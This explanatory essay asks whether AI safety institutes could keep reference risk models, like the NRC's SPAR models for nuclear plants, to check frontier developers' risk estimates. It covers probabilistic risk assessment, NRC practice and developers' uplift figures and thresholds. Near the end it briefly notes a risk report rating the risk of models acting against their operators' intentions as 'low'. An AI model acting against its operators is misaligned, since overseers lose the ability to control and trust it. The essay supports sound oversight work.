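# Government-maintained reference risk models for checking frontier AI developers' estimates

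## What a reference risk model is and who might keep one for AI

A reference risk model, or reference model, is a quantitative model of how a harm could come about. A public body keeps and runs the model to check a company's own estimate of that harm. The practice comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps such models, called SPAR models, for the reactors it oversees. Public bodies that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, might keep something similar for harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

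The case for a second risk model starts with developers' conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing a frontier system, and it usually also produces the main estimate of how dangerous the release would be. This developer estimate may be a number or a statement that implies a level of risk, such as that the system adds little to what an attacker could already do. A government cannot take the estimate on trust because of the conflict of interest, but it cannot ignore it either, because the company knows its own system better than any outsider does. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government cannot rely solely on the companies to assess and manage these risks. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims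 still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or give to vendors they have picked. This is a little overstated, because government institutes also test models, though mostly with the companies' consent.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

SPAR models are a form of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists accident sequences, gives each a frequency and a consequence, and adds them up. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces PRA to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. That study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the two diagrams PRA depends on.

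Both diagrams are based on a 1981 definition of risk by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adopt in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Under this definition, describing a risk means giving a scenario (one defined path to harm), its likelihood, and its consequences.

Take a nuclear plant that draws electricity from the grid to cool its reactor, with invented numbers throughout. The grid connection fails once in ten years. This is the initiating event, and its frequency is 0.1 per year. Backup generators should then start, and one time in a hundred they do not. The crew then has a few hours to restore power some other way, and one time in ten it runs out of time. The one in a hundred and the one in ten are conditional probabilities, which hold only if the earlier steps have already gone wrong. An event tree starts from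 the initiating event and splits at every step into success and failure, which here gives three paths:

| Path | Frequency per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, generators start | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | none | $0 |
| Grid and generators fail, crew restores power | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | $10 million | $9,000 |
| Grid and generators fail, crew does not restore power | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | $5 billion | $500,000 |

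The total is $509,000 a year, and nearly all of it comes from a sequence that is expected to happen about once in 10,000 years. A real assessment covers far more sequences. Nuclear engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the reactor core to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

A fault tree supplies the numbers at the branches. It works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and joins those causes with AND and OR. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start 5 percent of the time. Both must fail (AND), and if they fail independently the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But both also draw on one fuel tank, and bad fuel has a 0.0075 chance of stopping both. Either route is enough (OR), so the total is about 0.01. An analyst who forgets the tank will estimate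 that the core damage sequence happens once in 40,000 years instead of once in 10,000, which is a quarter of the correct frequency, even if every other number in the model is right.

The same diagrams can describe harm from AI. In one event tree that Touzet and colleagues sketch, the initiating event is the release of an inadequately safeguarded model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model for cyberattacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

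Drawing such a tree takes an afternoon. Filling in the numbers is much harder, because there are no decades of failure records and because attackers, unlike equipment, change their behaviour when something does not work. Jackson and colleagues add that classical PRA assumes analysts can list the ways of failing in advance, which is a poor fit for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the steps of an attack share a cause, like generators that share a fuel tank. Most current AI risk models nevertheless treat the steps as independent. One response is to ask for less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors trace pathways from a system's characteristics to harms in society and place each risk in a band, with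 the assumptions written down, rather than compute a single probability from past failures.

### Three ways to check a company's figure

Suppose the plant's operator forgets to account for the fuel tank and reports that this sequence leads to core damage once in 40,000 years. What can a public body do with that figure?

Its staff can read the company's reasoning and ask where the 5 percent came from, whether the evidence supports it, and which events the company left out. This takes little work and will expose a bad argument, but it will expose the missing tank only if a reviewer happens to think of fuel.

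It can obtain the company's model and rerun it. This catches calculation errors and lets staff change one input to see how much the answer changes. But the rerun will still omit the tank, because the company's model does.

Alternatively, the agency can run its own model. Its engineers draw their own trees, choose their own inputs where they can get them, and arrive at a figure of once in 10,000 years. The gap between the two figures doesn't show which is right, but the agency can trace it branch by branch to the fuel tank and then ask the company a precise question. Only this kind of check needs a reference model. The check is only as independent as its inputs, so if the agency uses the company's 5 percent, it also takes on any error in that number.

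The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, makes similar distinctions for outside assessments of AI systems, although it is discussing tests rather than risk models. It separates "confirmation" of a developer's work, which includes both reviewing the method and repeating the tests, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply methods of their own choosing. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing the method alone will miss mistakes made in the testing. It adds that repeating the tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often find difficult to get.

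### The public bodies that might keep one

Three safety institutes, that is, public bodies that test frontier AI, are the obvious candidates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation founded in November 2023, with more than 100 technical specialists by Narayan's count. It has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). But *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have agreed to give it access before release. The institute uses that access to test for dangerous capabilities and look for weaknesses in safeguards.

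The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security.

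The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It therefore has statutory backing, while the other two bodies rely on agreements. A code of practice under the Act calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define what those are. The Office has also turned to outside contractors for risk modelling.

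The American centre's present condition makes it a doubtful candidate to take up the NRC's practice, though its place inside a measurement agency would otherwise suit it to the job. An Associated Press story from November 2026, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A reference model is of little use if outsiders suspect that someone has adjusted its answers for political reasons. The centre resumed some publication later that month, when it issued a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the change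 in risk, or in one of the quantities that make it up, that comes from access to an AI model.

### Capability is not risk

The British and American institutes mostly report what a model can do, and sometimes what it tends to do in a simulation. Neither is an estimate of how much harm to expect from the model.

In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AI models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. To turn that gain into an expected number of successful attacks, an analyst would need to know how many people attempt such attacks, how often they try, which step usually defeats them and how much damage a success does. The same test score can go with very different increases in successful attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and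 AI helps with only one. If AI raises attackers' success rate at that step from 10 percent to 50, successful attacks rise fivefold. If practised criminals already manage the step 90 percent of the time and AI lifts them to 95, successful attacks rise by less than 6 percent.

UK AISI warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast, because its evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. Touzet and colleagues similarly describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

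Some of the institute's work comes closer to a usable input. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An analyst could put this result into a tree because it measures uplift on a defined step and has an error range. The analyst would still need the rest of the tree, including estimates of how many people would try and how many of them could carry out their protocols in a laboratory.

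The institute also has some experience with fault trees. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes using fault tree analysis, borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety, to map the risks of autonomous systems, and building frameworks that relate test results to real-world cyber risk. The institute withholds some of its methods for security reasons, so its work may be more advanced than its publications suggest.

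### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed that a government keep SPAR-like models for AI. The idea extends nuclear practice, and the closest proposals leave out different parts of it.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, outline a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The regulators would not run models themselves. A public body could borrow the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the Touzet proposal. The paper sets out six steps for building a quantitative model and applies them to cyberattacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research on quantitative risk assessment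 and for ways to let third parties validate developers' assessments, but does not specify who those third parties should be.

The closest proposal to a reference model comes from the workshop of 22 experts behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues. Some participants argued that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk models, and that external evaluators should validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. An evaluator who did all of that would have most of a reference model. The paper also supports having more than one model of the same harm, because agreement between models built on different assumptions increases confidence in the estimate, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. It calls for institutions able to maintain risk models over time but does not assign that job to governments. Participants saw a need for a body independent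 of both government and industry to support the sharing of sensitive information.

One of the workshop's conditions was that the organisation auditing a developer should not also provide services to it, which would be awkward for UK AISI in particular. The institute describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs" and works with them on safety improvements, which is part of what developers get in return for access. If it kept a reference model, it would be checking estimates that rest partly on safeguards it had helped to strengthen, so the modelling team would probably have to work apart from the staff who advise the companies.

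## How the NRC builds and runs its SPAR models

The SPAR models grew out of two simplified event trees that NRC analysts used in the early 1980s, one for pressurised water reactors and one for boiling water reactors, the two types that American utilities run. The analysts worked in the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which the NRC set up in 1979 to study faults and mishaps at working reactors and estimate how close each one came to damaging the core. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, traces the programme to a panel that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. The panel was not sure that the study had found every important accident sequence, and it wanted the NRC to analyse real events as they occurred.

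Two trees could not represent the differences between plants, so the NRC replaced them with a model for each site. Michael Cheok of the NRC staff describes 72 models in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee* (2005), the transcript of a meeting with expert advisers. By then the models included support systems, such as cooling water, and an uncertainty range for each input.

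The NRC also tried a simpler tool, a notebook for each plant with precalculated risk tables that showed staff roughly how important a fault was. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), the tables became less accurate as plants changed their equipment. In 2012 the NRC dropped them in favour of SPAR, which it found easier to keep current than dozens of sets of tables.

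Most SPAR models cover an accident only up to core damage, not the release of radioactivity or the harm to people. The NRC has been working on one study that covers all three, for a single site with two reactors. That study was under way by 2015, and in October 2024 Coyne was still reporting progress toward completing it.

### Building the model of a plant

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, build and update the models under agreements with the NRC. They base each model on the plant's design and operating procedures, and they use the same conventions for every plant.

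The style covers both the structure of the model and the names in it. SPAR models use small event trees with large fault trees behind the branches, whereas some licensees use large event trees and small fault trees. Every basic event (the failure of one part in one way) has a label giving the component, its tag number and how it failed. Cheok told the advisers that an analyst who knows one SPAR model can therefore use all of them. Licensees' models differ in terminology and run on at least four software packages.

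SPAR models also use standard success criteria, which specify how much equipment has to work for a step to succeed. Cheok gave the example of "feed and bleed", an emergency way of cooling the core in which operators pump water in and let it out through relief valves. SPAR models assumed that both relief valves had to open, while a licensee might have an analysis showing that one was enough. As a made-up illustration, suppose each valve fails to open 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. The step fails about 2 percent of the time if both valves must open, but only 0.01 percent of the time if one is enough. The two models' failure rates for this step therefore differ by a factor of about 200, even though both models assume the valves are equally reliable.

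Most of the numbers come from equipment failure reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, collects from the plants. The NRC and the Idaho laboratory code these reports into a database, remove the proprietary details, and publish industry-wide averages without plant names. Coyne presents this as a way to meet the NRC's policy that the data behind its risk assessments should be public where appropriate. It also lets the companies share failure records without exposing any one plant.

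By default, a SPAR model assumes that a plant's pumps and generators are average, so it makes a badly maintained plant look safer than it is and a well-run plant look less safe. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2005 meeting, objected to the staff that generic data might not apply to a particular plant and that they removed the influence of its safety culture. Cheok agreed that the data average out safety culture, but defended using them because the NRC wanted to compare plants without differences in local data getting in the way. Another adviser, Richard Denning, liked the generic data as long as analysts also tested how much the results changed when they used the plant's own data.

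The NRC has largely adopted Denning's version. Under its *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), model builders note where their data differ significantly from the licensee's and may run sensitivity studies to measure the effect. They need explicit approval to put plant-specific data into the permanent model, and they must mark the change visibly. An analyst studying a single event can use plant-specific data more freely.

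Some failures are so rare that even the whole industry has too little experience to estimate their frequency directly. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) discusses losses of cooling water, which can both shut a reactor down and disable the equipment that should then protect it. The NRC's records contained no complete loss of service water, one of the main cooling systems, and only one possible loss of another, component cooling water. A record with no events gives only an upper limit on the frequency. Zero failures in 3,000 reactor-years would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about one per 1,000 reactor-years. The modellers therefore build a fault tree for the cooling system and estimate its failure frequency from the much better known failure rates of its pumps and valves. The NRC worked out this method with the Electric Power Research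 Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, but they could not agree on how to estimate common-cause failures, such as bad fuel stopping both generators.

SPAR models have used a separate standard procedure, SPAR-H, to estimate how often operators fail at a task. Cheok expected licensees to make more detailed estimates, because they have their own emergency procedures at hand and the NRC may not. In the NRC's *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events* (2024), staff tried a newer method on several of the operator errors that most affect the models' results.

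The finished trees go into SAPHIRE, a program that the NRC maintains and that NASA also uses. SAPHIRE combines the event trees and fault trees into cut sets. A cut set is a minimal combination of failures that is enough to cause core damage. The plant with two generators and one fuel tank from the earlier example has two:

| Cut set | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Grid fails, both generators fail independently, crew runs out of time | 0.1 × 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.000025 |
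| Grid fails, bad fuel stops both generators, crew runs out of time | 0.1 × 0.0075 × 0.1 = 0.000075 |

They add up to the same 0.0001 a year as before, and the fuel tank accounts for three quarters of it. The list for a real plant is far longer, and an analyst reads it from the top to see what contributes most to the risk. SAPHIRE can also recalculate the CDF with a component out of service, and NRC analysts mostly use it for this.

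### Keeping the models in order

Each plant has one SPAR model of record at any time. Analysts try out changes on a copy with a different identifier, and the contractor archives old versions. Without these controls, two NRC offices could give a licensee different answers about the same fault, and nobody could reproduce a rating from three years earlier.

Analysts who find an error enter it in a database. The contractor tracks any error that could noticeably change the results until someone has corrected it or shown that it is insignificant. Users are notified of serious errors. The contractor also logs suggested improvements, including those it rejects.

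The contractor reviews a new or revised model internally, and then the NRC's project manager does an acceptance review. The manager's checklist includes rerunning the model to confirm its CDF. It also includes comparisons of the top 50 cut sets and of the top 50 "Birnbaum measures". A component's Birnbaum measure is the CDF when the component has certainly failed minus the CDF when it certainly works. For larger changes, the NRC can bring in an outside contractor. The documentation should let an experienced analyst who had no part in the work reconstruct most of the result with reasonable effort.

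Each plant's model also comes with a manual. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010), one appendix has a table of the differences between the SPAR model and the licensee's PRA. When the two give different results for a new fault, an analyst can look there first for the reason. Licensees can also see the NRC's model, since the quality plan lists power plant staff among SPAR's users and requires the contractor to log each release to a utility.

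The agency wrote this plan in 2006, when the models were already in regular use, after its Inspector General recommended a formal written process for keeping them representative of the plants. NRC documents describe the goal as modeling each plant "as-built, as-operated," which is the hardest part of the job. A model can be correct when it is finished and wrong a year later because the plant has installed another generator.

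Cheok acknowledged in 2005 that licensees had no duty to tell the NRC when they updated their PRAs. The staff often learned of a change only when they were about to rate a fault, because the licensee then had a reason to point out that the NRC's model was out of date. In 2013 the NRC conceded that there were practical limits to keeping up with more than 100 plants, and hoped that licensees might send information voluntarily.

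Coyne reports that, as of October 2024, the NRC had 67 models covering every operating plant and another six for new reactor designs. All 67 included earthquakes and high winds. Only 23 included fire, although the NRC's 2015 report *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* already listed 22 models with fire and external hazards. The NRC was raising the number of models it updated each year from six to twelve, which would cut the time needed to update all 67 from eleven years to between five and six.

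The NRC was already aiming for 10 to 12 significant updates a year in the 2015 report, but the staff managed six because they were short of resources. The 2020 inspection manual describes 10 to 12 as typical, which is hard to reconcile with Coyne's figure of six. The yearly log on the NRC's *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena* page probably explains some of the discrepancy. It records 226 modifications to SPAR models in fiscal 2019, 150 in 2020 and 173 in 2021, but these include changes made for a single inspection case. Only six models a year received the latest information from the licensee's PRA in 2021 and 2022, and seven did in 2023.

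The work appears to have continued since then. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) used new SPAR models with updated inputs to examine the emergency power systems of 93 reactors. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

### Rating findings and screening events

NRC analysts use SPAR mainly for two jobs. They rate the faults that inspectors find, and they screen operating events for near misses.

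Rating starts when an inspector notices a problem. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the problem counts as a performance deficiency if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes an inspection finding and is rated green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of significance. The NRC can increase its oversight of a plant based on the colour.

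Staff sort most findings without running a model. They answer a list of screening questions, such as whether two separate safety systems were out of action for more than 24 hours. If every answer is no, the finding is green and staff evaluate it no further. If any answer is yes, an analyst carries out a detailed risk evaluation with SPAR. The analyst sets the failed equipment to "failed" in the model, reruns the model, and compares the new CDF with the old one. If the result is above green, the NRC asks for the licensee's view before it decides.

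The staff also used SPAR to help justify the questions. The 24-hour limit was a matter of judgement, which the staff checked by running the models of two plants with a diesel generator and a service water pump out of service together. That combination could take a finding above green in three days, so 24 hours looked reasonably cautious. In an earlier test, the staff applied the questions to the known precursor events of 1996. The questions missed no serious events, though the test covered only 13 events at running reactors.

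In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a leaner oversight process, and in May it revised the rules for initial screening so that minor problems drop out sooner. Fewer borderline problems may now reach a SPAR run. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, notes that the revision does not change how the NRC screens findings above green.

The SPAR models don't cover some hazards. In 2020, for example, the NRC had no probabilistic risk assessment models that its inspectors could use for spent fuel pools, so it used another procedure to rate problems with the pools.

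Event screening is the job the original two trees did. For an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, an analyst in the precursor programme calculates the probability of core damage given that the event happened. For a period in which some equipment was degraded, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. A degraded condition that adds at least 1e-6, or one in a million, counts as a precursor. The NRC classes anything from 1e-4 upward as an important precursor and reports anything from 1e-3 upward to Congress.

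In an invented example, a plant finds that one of its diesel generators could not have started at any time in the past 30 days. The plant's normal CDF is 1e-5 a year, or once in 100,000 years, in both the SPAR model and the licensee's PRA. With the generator out, CDF rises to 1e-4 a year in the SPAR model and 2e-5 in the licensee's. The added probability of core damage is the increase in CDF multiplied by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted.

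| | SPAR model | Licensee's PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal CDF, per year | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| CDF with the generator out, per year | 1e-4 | 2e-5 |
| Increase, per year | 9e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Added probability over 30 days (increase × 30/365) | 7.4e-6 | 8.2e-7 |
| Precursor (1e-6 or more)? | Yes | No |

The two models give the same normal CDF, but the increase caused by the generator fault is nine times as large in SPAR as in the licensee's model. A CDF is a sum, and different sums can have the same total, so comparing the normal CDFs would not reveal this difference. Suppose the generator normally fails 5 percent of the time in both models. Taking it out of service raises that to 100 percent, so every cut set that contains the generator's failure becomes 20 times as frequent. For the total to rise tenfold, as it does in SPAR, those cut sets must make up about 47 percent of the normal CDF. For it to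 double, as in the licensee's model, they need only make up about 5 percent. The licensee's engineers attribute most of the plant's risk to other cut sets, perhaps because they credit a backup power source that the SPAR model leaves out.

### How SPAR compares with the licensees' models

The NRC's best-known comparison of its SPAR models with licensees' own probabilistic risk assessments covered normal core damage frequencies. The NRC made the comparison during site visits in 2005, and about 80 percent of the SPAR figures were within a factor of two of the licensee's. It attributed most of the differences to its use of industry-average data, and some of the large ones to a few key assumptions.

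A factor of two is close for numbers this small. But the agreement means less than it would if the models had been built independently. Nilesh Chokshi, who introduced the staff's work at the 2005 meeting, said that SPAR development was closely tied to the plants' own PRAs. The Idaho laboratory has also compared every SPAR model with the licensee's at the level of cut sets to find and resolve differences. If both models leave out the same fuel tank, comparing their results won't reveal the omission.

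The staff knew that matching totals could mislead. Cheok explained that the top cut sets might cover 90 to 95 percent of the CDF and still omit important components, because those components belonged to accidents that contributed little to the total. His team had therefore begun comparing Birnbaum measures too, which would have exposed the disagreement over the generator. They did not find many differences, but he called those they found "quite enlightening".

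In 2009 teams that included industry experts reviewed two SPAR models, one for each reactor type, against the professional standard for nuclear PRAs. They judged SPAR "an appropriate tool to provide a check on the utility PRA" and to prompt questions about it, but qualified this judgement by citing the Idaho laboratory's limited resources and access to data. They also asked for improvements, and the NRC finished the high-priority ones by August 2015. The reviewers examined only two of more than 70 models and approved them for checking a utility's PRA, which is easier than replacing it. The NRC does not maintain SPAR to the standard it demands of a licensee's PRA when the licensee wants to change the terms of its licence.

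Industry's main complaint about SPAR models is that they are conservative, meaning they overstate risk. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports both sides. It was written after the agency had considered using licensees' models instead and dropped the idea. Some people in the industry held that equipment failures in a SPAR model were more likely to end in core damage than the same failures in a licensee's model. NRC staff replied that SPAR models were generally less detailed, but that missing detail did not necessarily raise the risk estimate. They attributed most differences to input assumptions and boundary conditions rather than to the model itself.

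The reply does not fully answer the complaint, because inputs can be conservative too. The rule that both relief valves must open is an input assumption, and it raises the estimated risk. Schroeder and colleagues also found that SPAR's estimates of how often cooling and other support systems fail were typically higher than the industry's, mainly because of common-cause failures. The NRC responded by looking into whether its common-cause data were too pessimistic. But the higher estimates are not necessarily wrong. Schroeder and colleagues point out that support systems can both cause a shutdown and protect the plant afterwards, and that a PRA that ignores this understates the importance of their components. SPAR's treatment of common causes, support systems and grid failures is in some cases more sophisticated than the licensee's. The complaint is therefore probably partly true of particular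 systems, but much less true of SPAR in general.

The harshest comparison comes from Lochbaum (2015), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. *Atomic Speedometers* likens the licensee's PRA to a car's speedometer and SPAR to a police radar gun. It compares the two sides' risk estimates for the yellow and red findings that the NRC had issued since 2000. The NRC's estimate was higher in all twelve comparisons, by factors ranging from two, for a backup shutdown system at the Oconee plant, to nearly 800, for flood protection at Watts Bar. The estimates were within a factor of about seven in six comparisons and more than 35 times apart in four. Lochbaum concluded that nobody could base decisions on the two sets of models until they agreed better.

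The sample exaggerates the problem for two reasons. First, the NRC rates a finding yellow or red because it considers the finding serious, so the sample was unlikely to include cases where SPAR gave a low figure and the licensee a high one. Second, three of the four largest gaps involve flooding, which many SPAR models did not yet cover at the time. Disputes about flooding were therefore likely to depend on special calculations rather than on the models the NRC had benchmarked in 2005.

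Even so, Lochbaum was right to compare estimates of how much a specific fault increases risk, because that is what the NRC uses SPAR to estimate. The typical gap in his figures is a factor of around ten, far wider than the factor of two for normal CDFs. It is about as large as the gap in the generator example, and enough to move a fault across a threshold. But his conclusion goes too far. Police would learn nothing from a radar gun that always matched the speedometer. Disagreements are useful if the NRC can trace them to a cause, which is why it keeps a table of differences for each plant.

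### What the NRC had to work with

The NRC could do all this with a fairly small set of models because American reactors are so alike. They come in two basic types, and reactors at the same site can often share a model, so 67 models are enough for more than 90 reactors. A fault tree for a diesel generator at one plant needs only moderate changes to fit another. The NRC could accept some models going a decade without a full update only because plant designs also change slowly.

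The NRC also had decades of failure data pooled across the industry. A single plant has too few generator failures to estimate a rate with any confidence, but about a hundred plants reporting to one body have enough. The data cover ordinary breakdowns much better than disasters, and the purpose of PRA is to estimate the risk of disasters from data on ordinary breakdowns. Where those data were missing too, as with some human errors, the modellers had to rely on judgement.

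Nearly every plant had its own PRA, which the NRC could compare with SPAR. The licensee's engineers knew the plant better and had modelled it in more detail, so the comparison exposed mistakes in SPAR as well as in the licensee's PRA. The NRC relies heavily on this check, but it warns in its rules that for accidents during shutdown and some other conditions, industry models may be limited, obsolete or nonexistent. Reviewers then compare the SPAR model with one for a similar plant or with published studies, and in extreme cases they ask experts whether the result looks reasonable. For most AI harms, a safety institute would have to start with these fallback checks.

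## Finding a developer estimate that can be checked

NRC analysts can usually compare a SPAR result with a licensee's number in the same unit. A safety institute would first have to find a developer's number. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results, and safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

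A developer estimate could be a probability or an expected amount of harm, a measured quantity such as a test score, a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold, or a verbal level such as "low". Developers publish many estimates of the last three kinds, but few of these pages include one of the first kind.

### Probabilities and expected harm

A probability of a defined harm, or an expected loss per year, would be the easiest estimate to check. An institute could model the same scenario and compare its result with the developer's, as the NRC does with core damage frequencies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish such a figure for any of their models. Critics would quote the figure for years, and the company would probably struggle to defend it with so little data.

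Executives sometimes give personal estimates of AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. No risk model could reproduce that figure, because Amodei specified no scenario, date or amount of harm, and was talking about AI in general rather than any one system.

### Measured quantities

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

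An institute with the same records could reproduce the eightfold figure, but that would only confirm that Anthropic had counted correctly. To use the figure in a risk model, someone has to translate it into a risk factor. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried the first step of this translation (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as wordy as before 2025, and applies standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. Each of these models implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

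The next step is to convert the speedup in researchers' output into a speedup in model improvement. Kwa's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2026) offers a simple way to do this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the growth of compute multipliers speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. Kwa's minimum of 2 would therefore make compute multipliers grow about 1.4 times as fast. Capability as a whole would accelerate by less, because training compute is still growing at its old rate. The minimum acceleration in capability implied by an eightfold increase in code is therefore less than 1.4, although the true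 figure could be much higher.

Uplift trials measure something closer to harm. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet, an uplift of about 2.5 times. A modeller could apply this figure to the planning step of a scenario, but multiplying the chance of success at that step by 2.5 assumes that a plan's chance of working is proportional to its score. If only nearly perfect plans work, a rise from 25 to 63 percent might change the chance of success very little.

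### Thresholds

In a safety framework, a company defines levels of capability at which it promises extra precautions, and it judges whether a model has reached them. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when the company observes capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1, the filing that precedes a stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

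The other two companies make similar judgements. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

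A reference model could use such statements to set an upper limit on harm. Suppose a company's threshold is an AI model that triples the share of novices who complete some step in making a weapon, from 2 percent to 6. If the company judges that its AI model has not crossed the threshold, the institute can run the reference model with 6 percent at that step. Considering only that step, the result is the most harm possible if the company is right. If that much harm is tolerable, nobody needs a more exact figure. This method assumes that the threshold corresponds to a definite value of a risk factor. OpenAI's "meaningful help" does not, so the institute would have to choose the value itself.

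A threshold that the company says it has crossed can give a minimum in the same way, but often doesn't, because companies also declare thresholds crossed as a precaution. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Anthropic's announcement of November 10 has the same weakness, since it rests largely on expectations.

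### Verbal levels

Anthropic's risk reports sum up each danger in a word or two. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's latest edition rated the risk from automated research and development "low" and raised the rating for misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its operators' intentions, in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An outsider cannot tell whether that increase means the risk doubled or rose a thousandfold.

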